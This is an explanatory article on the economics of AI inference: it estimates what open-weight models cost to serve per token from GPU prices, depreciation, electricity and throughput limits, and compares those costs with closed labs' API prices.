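# Open-weight models as a benchmark for the cost of AI inference: what they cost to run, and what that says about closed labs' prices

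## What does it mean to use open-weight models as a price benchmark?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run within the terms of its licence. Releasing the weights does not by itself make a model open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. The weights are still enough to work out costs, because anyone who has them can rent or buy hardware, run the model and divide the bill by the amount of text it processes. Outsiders cannot do this for the models of closed labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not release their weights, so the public can see these labs' prices but has to guess at their costs. The benchmark uses the estimated cost of serving a comparable open-weight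 model as a reference price.

Interest in the method comes from a dispute over whether AI prices are too low to last. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* made a much-repeated version of the claim that they are. It argued that the labs are following Amazon and Uber, using investors' money to keep prices low until customers form a habit, and then raising them. With every complex query, it said, "the AI lab is effectively losing money on the transaction". A month later, Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, also described companies taking heavy losses on tokens, the units of text in which providers bill, and expected customers to pay more soon.

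Prices then fell. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that one index of token prices had dropped 54% from its late-May peak, from $2.07 to under $1 per million tokens. Another index, which tracks what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, was down 48% from February. Customers had moved to cheaper open-weight models, and the labs had cut their prices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief said in September the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch, which put it below some Chinese open-weight models.

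So the warning that AI might never again be as cheap as in March now looks wrong. AI companies could still be selling at a loss, since a growing subsidy would also make prices fall. In the latest version of this argument, Phillips (2026) observed in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the rent for GPUs, the processors that run the models, had risen during the year while token prices fell, and concluded that the industry's costs were "underwater" against what it can charge. Those two trends alone don't establish that. Rent is in dollars per hour and the token price is in dollars per million tokens, so comparing them requires knowing how many tokens a GPU processes in an hour. If that number grows faster than the rent, the cost per token falls even as rents rise.

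The other side answers that anyone can do this conversion with an open-weight model. Martin Alderson, a technology blogger, did so in August 2025. As lennxa, in *Are OpenAI and Anthropic Really Losing Money on Inference?*, recounts, he took the open-weight model DeepSeek V3, the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 GPU and the speed of that GPU's memory, and arrived at a third of a cent per million tokens of input. Goedecke, in *AI inference is obviously profitable*, and Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, have since made versions of the same argument with newer models. (Open-weight models also limit what closed labs can charge, because customers can switch to them, as Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, stresses. That is a point about competition, and it would hold even if nobody knew what serving a token costs.)

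### How a model answers a request

A token is a short piece of text. In English, it is about four characters or three quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page.

Answering a request, which engineers call inference, has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, and the limit is the speed of the GPU's arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer, normally one token at a time. Each decode step needs little arithmetic but a lot of data from memory, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch that data. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) ties the wait for the first word of an answer to prefill when prompts are long, and the time per token after that to decode.

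The data the GPU fetches includes the KV cache, which holds intermediate results (a "key" and a "value" in each attention layer) for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again at each step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that stores about 320 KiB per token. At that rate, a single conversation with a 128,000-token prompt takes up about 40 GiB, around half the memory of an H100.

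The rest of what the GPU fetches is the weights, which requests processed in the same batch can share. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each decode step the GPU loads the weights once for the whole batch, but has to read a separate KV cache for each request. A host with a hundred simultaneous users therefore loads the weights once for every hundred tokens, while a hobbyist with one user loads them for every token. This advantage shrinks as conversations get longer, because the GPU has to read more cache for each request. For Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Ho and colleagues calculate that a conversation of a million tokens adds 15 GB of reading per step, about as much as the parameters the model uses for each token.

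Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them, its active parameters, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts (MoE), is common among large open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the operator needs, and the number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Goedecke reckons that, apart from the extra memory, an MoE model at scale costs about as much to run as a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with the same number of active parameters.

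Models of this size do not fit on one GPU. Operators spread them over a node, which is a server that usually holds eight GPUs, or over a rack-scale system such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which connects 72. The recommended minimum for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is eight GB300 GPUs.

### How the provider bills it

Most developers pay by the token to use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests. Of the three main rates, output costs the most because decode is slow, new input costs less, and input the provider has already processed costs the least. These cache hits are frequent because each new turn of a conversation resends all the earlier ones, and a coding agent sends the same files repeatedly. Serving software such as vLLM compares the start of a prompt with stored blocks, 16 tokens at a time by default, and reuses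 the KV cache of the blocks that match. It can then skip prefill for that part, which *Tutti* (2026) says lowers the cost per token by up to about 90%.

According to OpenAI, each category of tokens is charged at its own rate, and the bill is the sum of these charges. Anthropic's price list gives the example of a coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost 62.5 cents if all the input is new, and 44.5 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens are cache hits.

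To compare one provider with another it helps to have a single figure, the blended price, which weights each rate by how much of each kind of token a customer uses. Wickham takes as typical for coding agents 20 tokens of input for every token of output, with 95% of the input from cache. Out of 21 tokens, then, 19 are cached input, one is new input and one is output:

blended price = (19 × cached rate + input rate + output rate) ÷ 21

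The table applies this formula to rates, in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and general price list, from OpenAI, and from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. It leaves out the surcharge that some providers add for storing input in the cache.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | 3.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 2.47 |
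| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (peak hours) | 0.44 | 0.014 | 1.32 | 0.10 |

GPT-6 Astra's input and output rates are 25% above those of Fable 5.2, but its blended price is 52% higher because it charges five times as much for cached input. Comparing only the input and output rates therefore understates the difference. The mix of token types also affects the indexes that Phillips cites, because agents' many cache hits lower the average price per token even where no provider has changed a rate.

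### Three meanings of "subsidised"

People who call AI subsidised may have any of three things in mind, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the narrowest sense, a lab sells at a loss when its price is below the computing cost of one more request, meaning the value of the GPU time the request uses. Such a lab loses more money the more it sells. Axios' sentence about losing money on the transaction describes this case. The cost also depends on who is buying the computing. Axios also reported that Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing below market rates, so OpenAI could in principle charge more than it pays but less than the same GPU time would cost anyone else.

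A price can exceed that benchmark and still not cover the full cost of serving, which includes GPUs that sit idle at night and usage by people who don't pay. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures cited in Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. If free users consumed one token for every token sold, the paid price would have to be twice the computing cost for serving to break even.

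Last, a price may cover all of that but not the company's other spending, such as training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and total expenses of $9.7 billion, including $2.7 billion for inference computing and $4.1 billion for training. By these estimates, customers paid well over the cost of inference, but the company still lost $5.2 billion. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds a similar pattern at OpenAI, with decent gross margins on running the models but an operating margin near zero after staff and marketing costs, even before research and development.

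The Axios article switches between these meanings. OpenAI's projected cash burn of $14 billion for 2026 reflects total spending, so it is weak evidence about any single query. The article also puts Anthropic's 2025 margin at about 40%, which is hard to reconcile with a loss on the typical transaction, though heavy users might still cost more than they pay.

The benchmark directly measures only the narrowest meaning of cost, the value of the GPU time used to produce a token. It partly covers the full cost of serving, because a careful estimate allows for hours when the hardware is not busy. But the idle time in that estimate is that of a hypothetical host of an open-weight model, which has no free users to support. The benchmark excludes training costs, because the host downloads the weights and pays nothing for their development. Wickham points out that Moonshot AI's investors bore that cost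 for Kimi K3. Goedecke bases his argument on this difference, since a lab, unlike a host, has to fund its next model from what it earns on the current one.

### From an open model's cost to a closed model's price

The inference runs in four steps. Wickham's calculation of November 2026 supplies figures for most of them.

It begins with the cost of serving an open-weight model:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the node ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

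Wickham estimates that a node running Kimi K3 costs about $23,000 a month, including the loan to buy it. At 6,000 tokens per second on each of eight GPUs, the node could process 124 billion tokens a month. If it delivers 75% of that possible output (75% utilisation), the cost is 25 cents per million tokens. The estimate assumes that a real service would reach the same throughput and utilisation, with the same mix of cached input, new input and output as the price it is compared with.

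The next step is to check the estimate against market prices. Many companies host the same open-weight models and sell access by the token, and several charge a blended $1.13 for Kimi K3. Alderson returned to the subject in March 2026 and relied on such prices alone, treating them as an upper limit on cost because the hosts must pay for their GPUs and "they're not charities". This assumes that the hosts don't sell at a loss, but Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest do, with venture capital making up the difference.

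The next step is to claim that the closed model costs about as much to serve as the open one. Alderson argues from size. He considers Qwen 3.5 broadly comparable in size to what Claude Opus 4.6 "is likely to be", but Anthropic has not published the figure, and Goedecke concedes that nobody outside the labs really knows. Wickham argues from quality, because in his own work Kimi K3 comes close to Claude Opus 5.5. But the claim also requires the models to use similar GPU time per token, and two models can give equally good answers with very different numbers of active parameters. Anyone who makes the claim is therefore assuming that either a guess at size or similar quality is a fair guide to the cost of serving.

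The last step is to compare the reference price with the closed lab's price. Opus 5.5's blended list price is $1.32, about five times Wickham's 25 cents. This comparison assumes that customers pay list prices and that a token represents the same amount of work on both sides. But Anthropic halves its rates for requests that can wait and negotiates discounts with large customers, and each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. The comparison does not work for flat-rate subscriptions. The $200 Claude plan, for example, may use computing worth many times its price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*.

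Errors in the steps of the estimate multiply. If a real service got half the throughput Wickham assumes, and Opus 5.5 took twice as much GPU time per token as Kimi K3, the reference price would be $1.00, and most of the gap to $1.32 would be gone.

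## What does an hour of a GPU node cost, and how much of it is electricity?

Wickham's 25 cents per million tokens rests on a node that costs $23,000 a month, or about $4 an hour for each of its eight GPUs. Someone who pays half as much for the hour gets tokens at half the cost, and what people pay for the same chip varies by far more than that. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, writes the conversion from hours to tokens in terms of throughput per second:

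cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

The operator pays the hourly cost of the hardware whether or not it is busy. Dividing that cost by the number of tokens the hardware produces in an hour gives the cost per token. A GPU that costs $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about 56 cents.

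The hourly cost and the throughput must both be per GPU or both per node, and the throughput must be what the machine achieves in use, which already accounts for utilisation. Patil ran Mixtral 8x7B, an older MoE model, on two H100s that together rent for $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost about $15 at one request per second, with 256 output tokens per request, and 87 cents at 25 requests per second.

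The cost per token also depends on which tokens one counts. Patil counts only output, but each request also carried 512 tokens of input, and including them would cut those costs to a third. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts both input and output on its benchmark dashboard. In a test that replays coding sessions, where most of the input comes from cache, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on a GB300 as low as 0.9 cents per million tokens, which isn't comparable to a price for output alone.

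### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

An owner pays for a GPU once, so its hourly cost depends on how many hours it will work. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 or more. Spread over five years, at 8,760 hours a year, $25,000 comes to 57 cents an hour.

Most owners also borrow, or have investors who expect a return. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, pays 7% on nearly all its debt because its signed customers have good credit, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Buyers of its plain bonds, which fund its next data centres, now want a return of 15% to 16%. The table shows the hourly cost of a $25,000 GPU if the owner repays the loan in equal yearly instalments and the chip is worth nothing at the end.

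| Useful life | No interest | 7% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $0.95 | $1.09 | $1.25 |
| 5 years | $0.57 | $0.70 | $0.85 |
| 6 years | $0.48 | $0.60 | $0.75 |

At 7% interest, cutting the chip's life from five years to three raises its hourly cost by more than half, while a sixth year lowers it by about 14%. The interest rate has a smaller effect, but a company that borrows at 15% has to run the chip for about seven years to match the hourly cost that a company borrowing at 7% reaches in five. Phillips expects borrowing costs to keep rising.

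The chip also needs a server, a network, a building with cooling, and a power connection. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50,000 per kilowatt. Without interest, that is $1.90 an hour for each kilowatt over a three-year life, $1.14 over five years and $0.95 over six. These figures are somewhat too high, because a building outlasts its chips and an owner can write it off more slowly.

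The staff cost of a GPU-hour depends almost entirely on how many GPUs share the staff. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, put the full cost of a mid-level security analyst in the United States at $78 an hour. If one engineer on the same pay looked after a single eight-GPU node full time, wages would add about $2.30 to every GPU-hour. Spread over 10,000 GPUs, the same salary would add about a fifth of a cent per GPU-hour.

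SemiAnalysis estimates that in July 2026 the total cost to a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company that buys in large volume, is $1.17 an hour for an H100, $1.73 for a B200 and $2.31 for a GB300. The H100 figure looks reasonable beside the table, where a five-year life at 7% accounts for 70 cents, leaving 47 cents for everything else. Wickham's $4 for a GB300 is what a much smaller buyer might pay.

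### How long does a GPU last?

Casoria and colleagues write off capital costs over three years, which they call standard practice in IT, because the technology goes out of date quickly. Some analysts apply the same period to AI chips because new ones come out so often. Digital Citizen's *nvidia a100 h100 and b200 rental prices rise* counters that old chips have been getting more expensive to rent.

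Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* makes the fullest case for a long GPU life. Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, uses the example of the A100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2020. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, and the spot price, for immediate use without a long contract, rose by 20%. Ornn calculates that a fully used A100 produces a million output tokens for 12 cents on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with 27 cents for an H100. The A100 is slower, but it rents for so much less that its tokens are cheaper. However, this result combines measurements from different serving setups, and on an older dense model the H100 is slightly cheaper per token.

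Ornn also compares rental prices by length of contract. A customer who rents an A100 for five years pays 80% of the one-month rate, even though the design will be more than eleven years old when the contract ends. The discount is much larger for the newer chips. The five-year B200 rate is 54% of the one-month rate, which implies that an hour in the fourth or fifth year is worth 31% of an hour now. These long-term prices are analysts' estimates, not binding offers.

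So the A100's record is good evidence about the A100 in a year of shortage, and Ornn's own figures point to a steep fall in the value of a B200. That fall need not shorten the B200's working life, because an owner gains by keeping an old chip on as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it, and even 31% of the current rent is several times the cost of a B200's power. But if the site has no spare power, the old chip uses electricity that a new one could turn into more tokens, and the owner may make more money by replacing it even if it is still profitable to run.

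On Ornn's figures, a B200 earns about 36% of its five-year rent in the first year. If its owner wrote it off in proportion to those earnings, depreciation per hour in that year would be nearly twice the straight-line figure.

### What other people pay for the same hour

In mid-October 2026 customers were renting H100s for $2.74 an hour, more than twice SemiAnalysis' figure for the cost of ownership. The median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Patil used Microsoft Azure's list price of $6.98, six times the ownership cost.

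List prices are a poor guide to what a lab pays for computing, because few large customers need to pay them. Patil puts reserved and spot capacity at 0.3 to 0.7 times the list price, or $2.09 to $4.89, a range that includes both October figures. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that when rents fell in 2025, the big clouds kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller companies undercut them.

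*What Does the Model See?* (2026), a study of AI video analysis, gives an extreme range of prices for an hour of an A100: $3.43 on Amazon's cloud, $3.67 on Azure, and 0.081 Swiss francs at the University of Zurich's computing rate. Work that cost about 2.60 francs at the university's rate would have cost $110 to $118 in the cloud. Five years of continuous use at the university's rate would bring in about 3,500 francs, which can hardly cover the purchase of the chip.

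GPU rents rose steeply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a market with almost nothing to rent early in the year. On Ornn's data, the rent for a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April (Tunguz, 2026, *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*). It then rose from $6.38 in early September to $8.92 in early December, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The same article gives lower figures from SemiAnalysis, a rise from $5.52 to $6.62 over those three months.

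Differences in method may explain part of the gap between the two indexes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from many kinds of seller, combined with surveys of contract prices. Contract prices have risen more slowly than spot rents. Silicon Data, a third data firm, found that B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, while 12-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts 14%, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

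In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, and that Anthropic handed chips back. New American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies also freed some capacity. Yet Ornn saw only one small dip in the on-demand market when the limits came in, and Silicon Data found no sign of weaker demand. SpaceX's reduced price was still above both indexes, so the cut may reflect a high earlier price more than a weaker market.

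The length of the commitment accounts for much of the remaining spread. Cape Fear Advisors collected what data-centre companies earn per megawatt: about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on recent three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year ones. If a B200 takes 2.17 kilowatts, those rates correspond to roughly $9.90, $5, and $2.40 to $4.60 an hour per B200. The conversion is rough because the contracts cover various chips and do not all measure megawatts in the same way, but it suggests that a customer who commits for five years can rent for not much more than the cost of ownership.

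This weakens Phillips's argument from rising rents. A company that bought its GPUs, or signed a long contract before the spring, pays no more when the spot price doubles. But if it could rent the chips to someone else, it gives up more income by using them itself. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December that some AI companies were renting out theirs. A lab can cover its own costs on a request and still earn less than it would by renting out the GPU.

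The choice of GPU price greatly affects the benchmark. With Wickham's throughput and utilisation unchanged, SemiAnalysis' $2.31 would lower the 25 cents to about 14, while $8.92, the B200 rent on Ornn's index, would raise it to 56. Both results are below the $1.32 blended price of Claude Opus 5.5, but the higher one leaves much less room for error in the other steps.

### Electricity's share of the hour

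A B200 needs about 2.17 kilowatts of power, including its share of the server, cooling and other data-centre overheads, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 22 cents an hour, an eighth of SemiAnalysis' hourly figure of $1.73.

SemiAnalysis' dashboard does not list power separately, but it labels the $1.73 a total cost of ownership, which normally includes power, so adding the 22 cents would probably count it twice. If the total does leave power out, electricity's share is 11% instead of 13%. Huang's $50,000 per kilowatt gives a similar share. Spread over five years, the infrastructure costs $1.14 per kilowatt-hour and the electricity 10 cents, which is 8% of the sum.

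Shan and colleagues measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on B200s at 50 tokens per second for each user. Better software alone raised throughput per megawatt from 300,000 tokens per second on the model's release day in April to nearly 500,000 by June 5th. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs $100 an hour. At 500,000 tokens per second, it produces 1.8 billion tokens an hour, so electricity costs 5.6 cents per million tokens, down from 9.3 cents in April. The full hourly cost of the B200s comes to 44 cents per million tokens at the same throughput.

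It is unclear whether Shan and colleagues' "token throughput" includes input tokens, but their other results suggest that it doesn't. They put the cost of a million output tokens on a GB300 at 15.6 cents, with eight input tokens for each output token. At $2.31 an hour per GPU, this implies that each GPU produces about 4,100 output tokens per second. The B200 figure works out at about 1,085 tokens per second. If those are all output tokens, the B200 is about a quarter as fast as the GB300, which is plausible given the GB300's better hardware and software. If eight-ninths of them are input tokens, the B200 is 34 times slower, which seems much less plausible. If the measure does include input, electricity would cost about 50 cents per million output tokens.

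The next table varies the electricity price and keeps the rest of the B200's hourly cost at $1.51. The American and European prices are the ones Knoop and Holtmann quote for businesses.

| Price per kWh | Power per hour | Total per hour | Power's share | Power per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.11 | $1.62 | 7% | $0.028 |
| $0.10 | $0.22 | $1.73 | 13% | $0.056 |
| $0.12 (US average) | $0.26 | $1.77 | 15% | $0.067 |
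| $0.27 (EU average) | $0.59 | $2.10 | 28% | $0.150 |
| $0.40 (Germany, Italy) | $0.87 | $2.38 | 36% | $0.222 |

Moving from the cheapest of these electricity prices to the most expensive would multiply an owner's power bill by eight but raise the total cost by less than half. The actual power bill is probably a little lower at every price, because the data centre sets aside 2.17 kilowatts for each chip and a chip does not always draw that much. For someone renting at $8.92 an hour, 22 cents of electricity is 2% of the price.

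### Why counting electricity alone gives such low costs

Some estimates of self-hosting costs are far below all of these. In January 2026 Knoop and Holtmann reported 0.1 to 4 cents per million tokens on consumer graphics cards, and concluded that running a model at home or in the office is 40 to 200 times cheaper than buying tokens from budget cloud models. They read the power draw from the card's sensors, divided the energy by the number of output tokens and multiplied by 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their estimate therefore leaves out the price of the card and the power the rest of the computer uses.

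Their best case is Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answering short prompts on an RTX 5090. The card drew 309 watts and used 12.6 watt-hours per million output tokens, which costs 0.15 cents. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes about 556 watt-hours on B200s by Shan and colleagues' figures, so model size explains much of the gap with data-centre costs. Long prompts erase most of the advantage. With 32,000 tokens of input, the same card used 1,146 watt-hours per million output tokens, because all the energy used to read the prompt is divided among the few tokens of a short answer.

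The RTX 5090 costs $2,000, or 11.4 cents an hour over the two-year life that Knoop and Holtmann assume. Power costs 3.7 cents an hour, so the hardware costs three times as much as the electricity even if the card runs continuously. The ratio is lower than for a B200 because consumer cards cost less per kilowatt of power drawn, at about $6,500 compared with Huang's figure of $50,000 for a complete data centre.

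Few small companies keep a card that busy. Knoop and Holtmann's example of a small team uses 30 million tokens a day, about 5% of the RTX 5090's maximum output. At that volume, the purchase price adds 9 cents per million tokens, about 60 times the cost of electricity. Knoop and Holtmann estimate hardware at 1 to 5 cents per million tokens, depending on the card and how heavily it is used. GPT-5 nano, one of the budget models in their comparison, cost 23 cents per million tokens with equal amounts of input and output. That is only about two and a half times the cost of running the small team's card once its purchase price is included.

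## What limits the number of tokens a node can produce?

Two speeds limit how many tokens a node can produce: how many arithmetic operations each GPU can perform per second, and how many bytes it can read from its memory per second. A GPU can calculate and read at the same time, so whichever takes longer limits the output.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models serving costs using these limits and the network delays between GPUs. He expects an H100 to reach 70% of its peak 2,000 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision and 75% of its 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and assumes it rents for $2 an hour. The examples below apply these figures to DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and takes up one byte per parameter at 8-bit precision.

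### Prefill and the arithmetic limit

For each token, the GPU multiplies by every active parameter and adds up the results. That makes two operations per active parameter, so

input tokens per second = operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

DeepSeek V3 needs 74 billion operations per token. An H100 could therefore process at most 27,000 input tokens per second, or 18,900 at 70% of its peak. At $2 an hour, a million input tokens then cost 2.9 cents, and 4.1 cents if the chip reaches only half its peak. (Long prompts cost more, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones and the formula leaves that work out.)

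Memory bandwidth rarely limits prefill, because the GPU reads the weights once for all the tokens in a prompt. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each one-byte parameter needs two operations per token, so arithmetic takes longer than reading once about 300 tokens use the same parameter. For an MoE model, this threshold is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is 18 for DeepSeek V3, which gives about 5,500 tokens, or a few long prompts.

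### Decode and the memory limit

In decode, each conversation contributes only one token per step, and it takes thousands of simultaneous conversations to reach the same point. The time for one step is the larger of these two:

memory time = (weights read + batch size × context length × KV cache per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second

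The cost per output token is the step time multiplied by the cost of the GPUs per second and divided by the batch size.

A node of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, too little for DeepSeek V3's 671 GB of weights, so the example uses two nodes. Their 16 GPUs can read 39.6 terabytes per second if, as Erdil assumes, they reach 75% of peak memory bandwidth. Each user has a context of 1,000 tokens, and Erdil puts the KV cache at about 60 KB per token. An MoE model chooses among blocks of parameters called experts, and in small batches the GPUs read only the experts that at least one token needs. DeepSeek V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so by Erdil's formula a batch of 32 tokens already uses 64% of them.

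| Users in batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per GPU | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 0.9 ms | 1,070 | 67 | $8.32 |
| 32 | 436 GB | 11.0 ms | 91 | 182 | $3.06 |
| 256 | 686 GB | 17.3 ms | 58 | 920 | $0.60 |
| 1,024 | 732 GB | 18.5 ms | 54 | 3,460 | $0.16 |
| 4,096 | 917 GB | 23.2 ms | 43 | 11,060 | $0.050 |
| 8,192 | 1,163 GB | 29.4 ms | 34 | 17,440 | $0.032 |

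The table's figures are upper limits that no real service reaches, because they leave out network communication and the arithmetic of attention. The speed for a single user is the least realistic. In Erdil's fuller model, one user could get at most 215 tokens per second from DeepSeek V3 on H100s.

Going from 256 simultaneous users to 1,024 cuts the cost per output token almost fourfold and slows each user by only 6%, because the GPUs have to read the same weights either way. As more users are added, their separate KV caches make up a growing share of the data the GPUs read. At about 9,500 users, arithmetic starts to take longer than reading, and output tokens cost 2.9 cents per million, the same as input tokens. Larger batches would slow every user without lowering the cost further.

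Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, derives a rule of thumb for this point in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Reiner Pope* (Patel, 2026). The batch should be at least 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters, and the factor of 300 has changed little across generations of Nvidia chips. Pope uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek and arrives at 2,000 to 3,000 conversations. But the parameter counts he gives, 700 billion total and 37 billion active, make the ratio 19 and the batch about 5,700. Pope notes that the rule also leaves out the KV cache, which raises the number further.

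He adds that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving them together. The factor is lower for DeepSeek V3, about 280 in the table, because generating a token for a single user uses only the active weights.

### One model, many costs

A host can choose any row of the table, so the cost of running an open-weight model depends on interactivity, the speed each user receives. Measured costs also rise with speed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on Nvidia's H200 at 73 cents per million tokens, counting input and output, when each user gets 37 tokens per second, and at 83 cents when each gets 41. Patil cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. If reading weights had been the only expense, the factor would have been six.

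Providers sell different points on this curve. Patel mentions "fast modes" for coding agents that cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributes most of the difference to smaller batches. Pope says a customer willing to wait much longer than normal would save little, because each conversation needs its own arithmetic and KV cache, and waiting doesn't let it share either. An H100 can read its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds, which corresponds to 41 tokens per second for each user. If a host made each step much longer, the GPU would have time to read the same data twice, but this wouldn't help.

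Erdil's model uses a language model's architecture and a GPU's specifications to find the highest speed at each cost, trying different numbers of GPUs, batch sizes and ways of dividing the work. For DeepSeek V3, the point he considers most efficient is 116 tokens per second for each user at $1.10 per million tokens, with 54 H100s and a batch size of 247.

That is far above the lower rows of the table, partly because of network delays and partly because Erdil assumes that customers value speed highly. To choose a point on the curve, he supposes that a token's value rises with the fourth power of its speed, so doubling the speed makes it worth sixteen times as much. Elsewhere he writes that the third power fits the market data. Customers who run coding agents overnight have much less reason to pay for speed, so a host can serve them in larger batches.

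The model matches the 2024 market reasonably well. A simple version came within a factor of two of the best speeds that hosts offered for Llama 3, a family of dense models from Meta. At first, the leading host of the 70-billion-parameter Llama performed better than the full version predicted was possible on its hardware. Erdil concluded that the host must be using speculative decoding, a way of producing several tokens per step, and the model fits once this is included. His explanation is plausible, though he did not confirm it with the host.

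The benchmark must therefore use the cost of running an open-weight model at the speed the closed lab offers its users. In the table, a host that gives each user 58 tokens per second has twelve times the cost of one that gives each user 43. Comparing a fast closed model with the cheapest way to run an open one would make the lab's margin look much too large.

### How serving techniques move the curve

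In an MoE model, the operator can put different experts on different GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Each GPU then has fewer weights to read and more room for KV cache. With 64 users per GPU, the 16 H100s in the example take 18.5 milliseconds per step, while 64 H100s would take 5.8 milliseconds, so each GPU would produce about three times as many tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also finds that output per node rises as more nodes share the experts.

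Communication between GPUs offsets part of this gain. Erdil puts the minimum delay for an exchange of data among GPUs at 6.8 microseconds. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, and if each needs four exchanges, they add 1.7 milliseconds to every step. Exchanges between nodes take longer, and the links there carry 50 GB per second for each GPU, compared with 450 GB per second inside a node. That is a large part of the appeal of rack-scale systems, where the fast links connect all 72 GPUs. The operator also needs enough customers, because the 64 GPUs in this example serve 4,096 users at once. Once each GPU holds only one expert, the experts can't be spread any further.

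If the same GPUs both process prompts (prefill) and generate answers (decode), a new prompt interrupts other users' answers. A prompt of 32,000 tokens would keep the 16 H100s busy for at least a tenth of a second, or nearly six decode steps. Many operators therefore use separate groups of machines for prefill and decode, which also lets them choose a suitable batch size for each. SemiAnalysis now tests this arrangement on several generations of GPUs, with each model's experts spread across many GPUs.

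One drawback is that the machines that process prompts have to send the KV cache to the machines that generate answers. For DeepSeek V3, a 32,000-token prompt produces 1.9 GB, which takes about 40 milliseconds over one 50 GB/s link. A model that stores 320 KiB per token, like the 70-billion-parameter example in the first section, would need about 200 milliseconds. For a small operator, another drawback is that if its customers switch from long prompts to long answers, one group of machines has too much work while the other sits idle.

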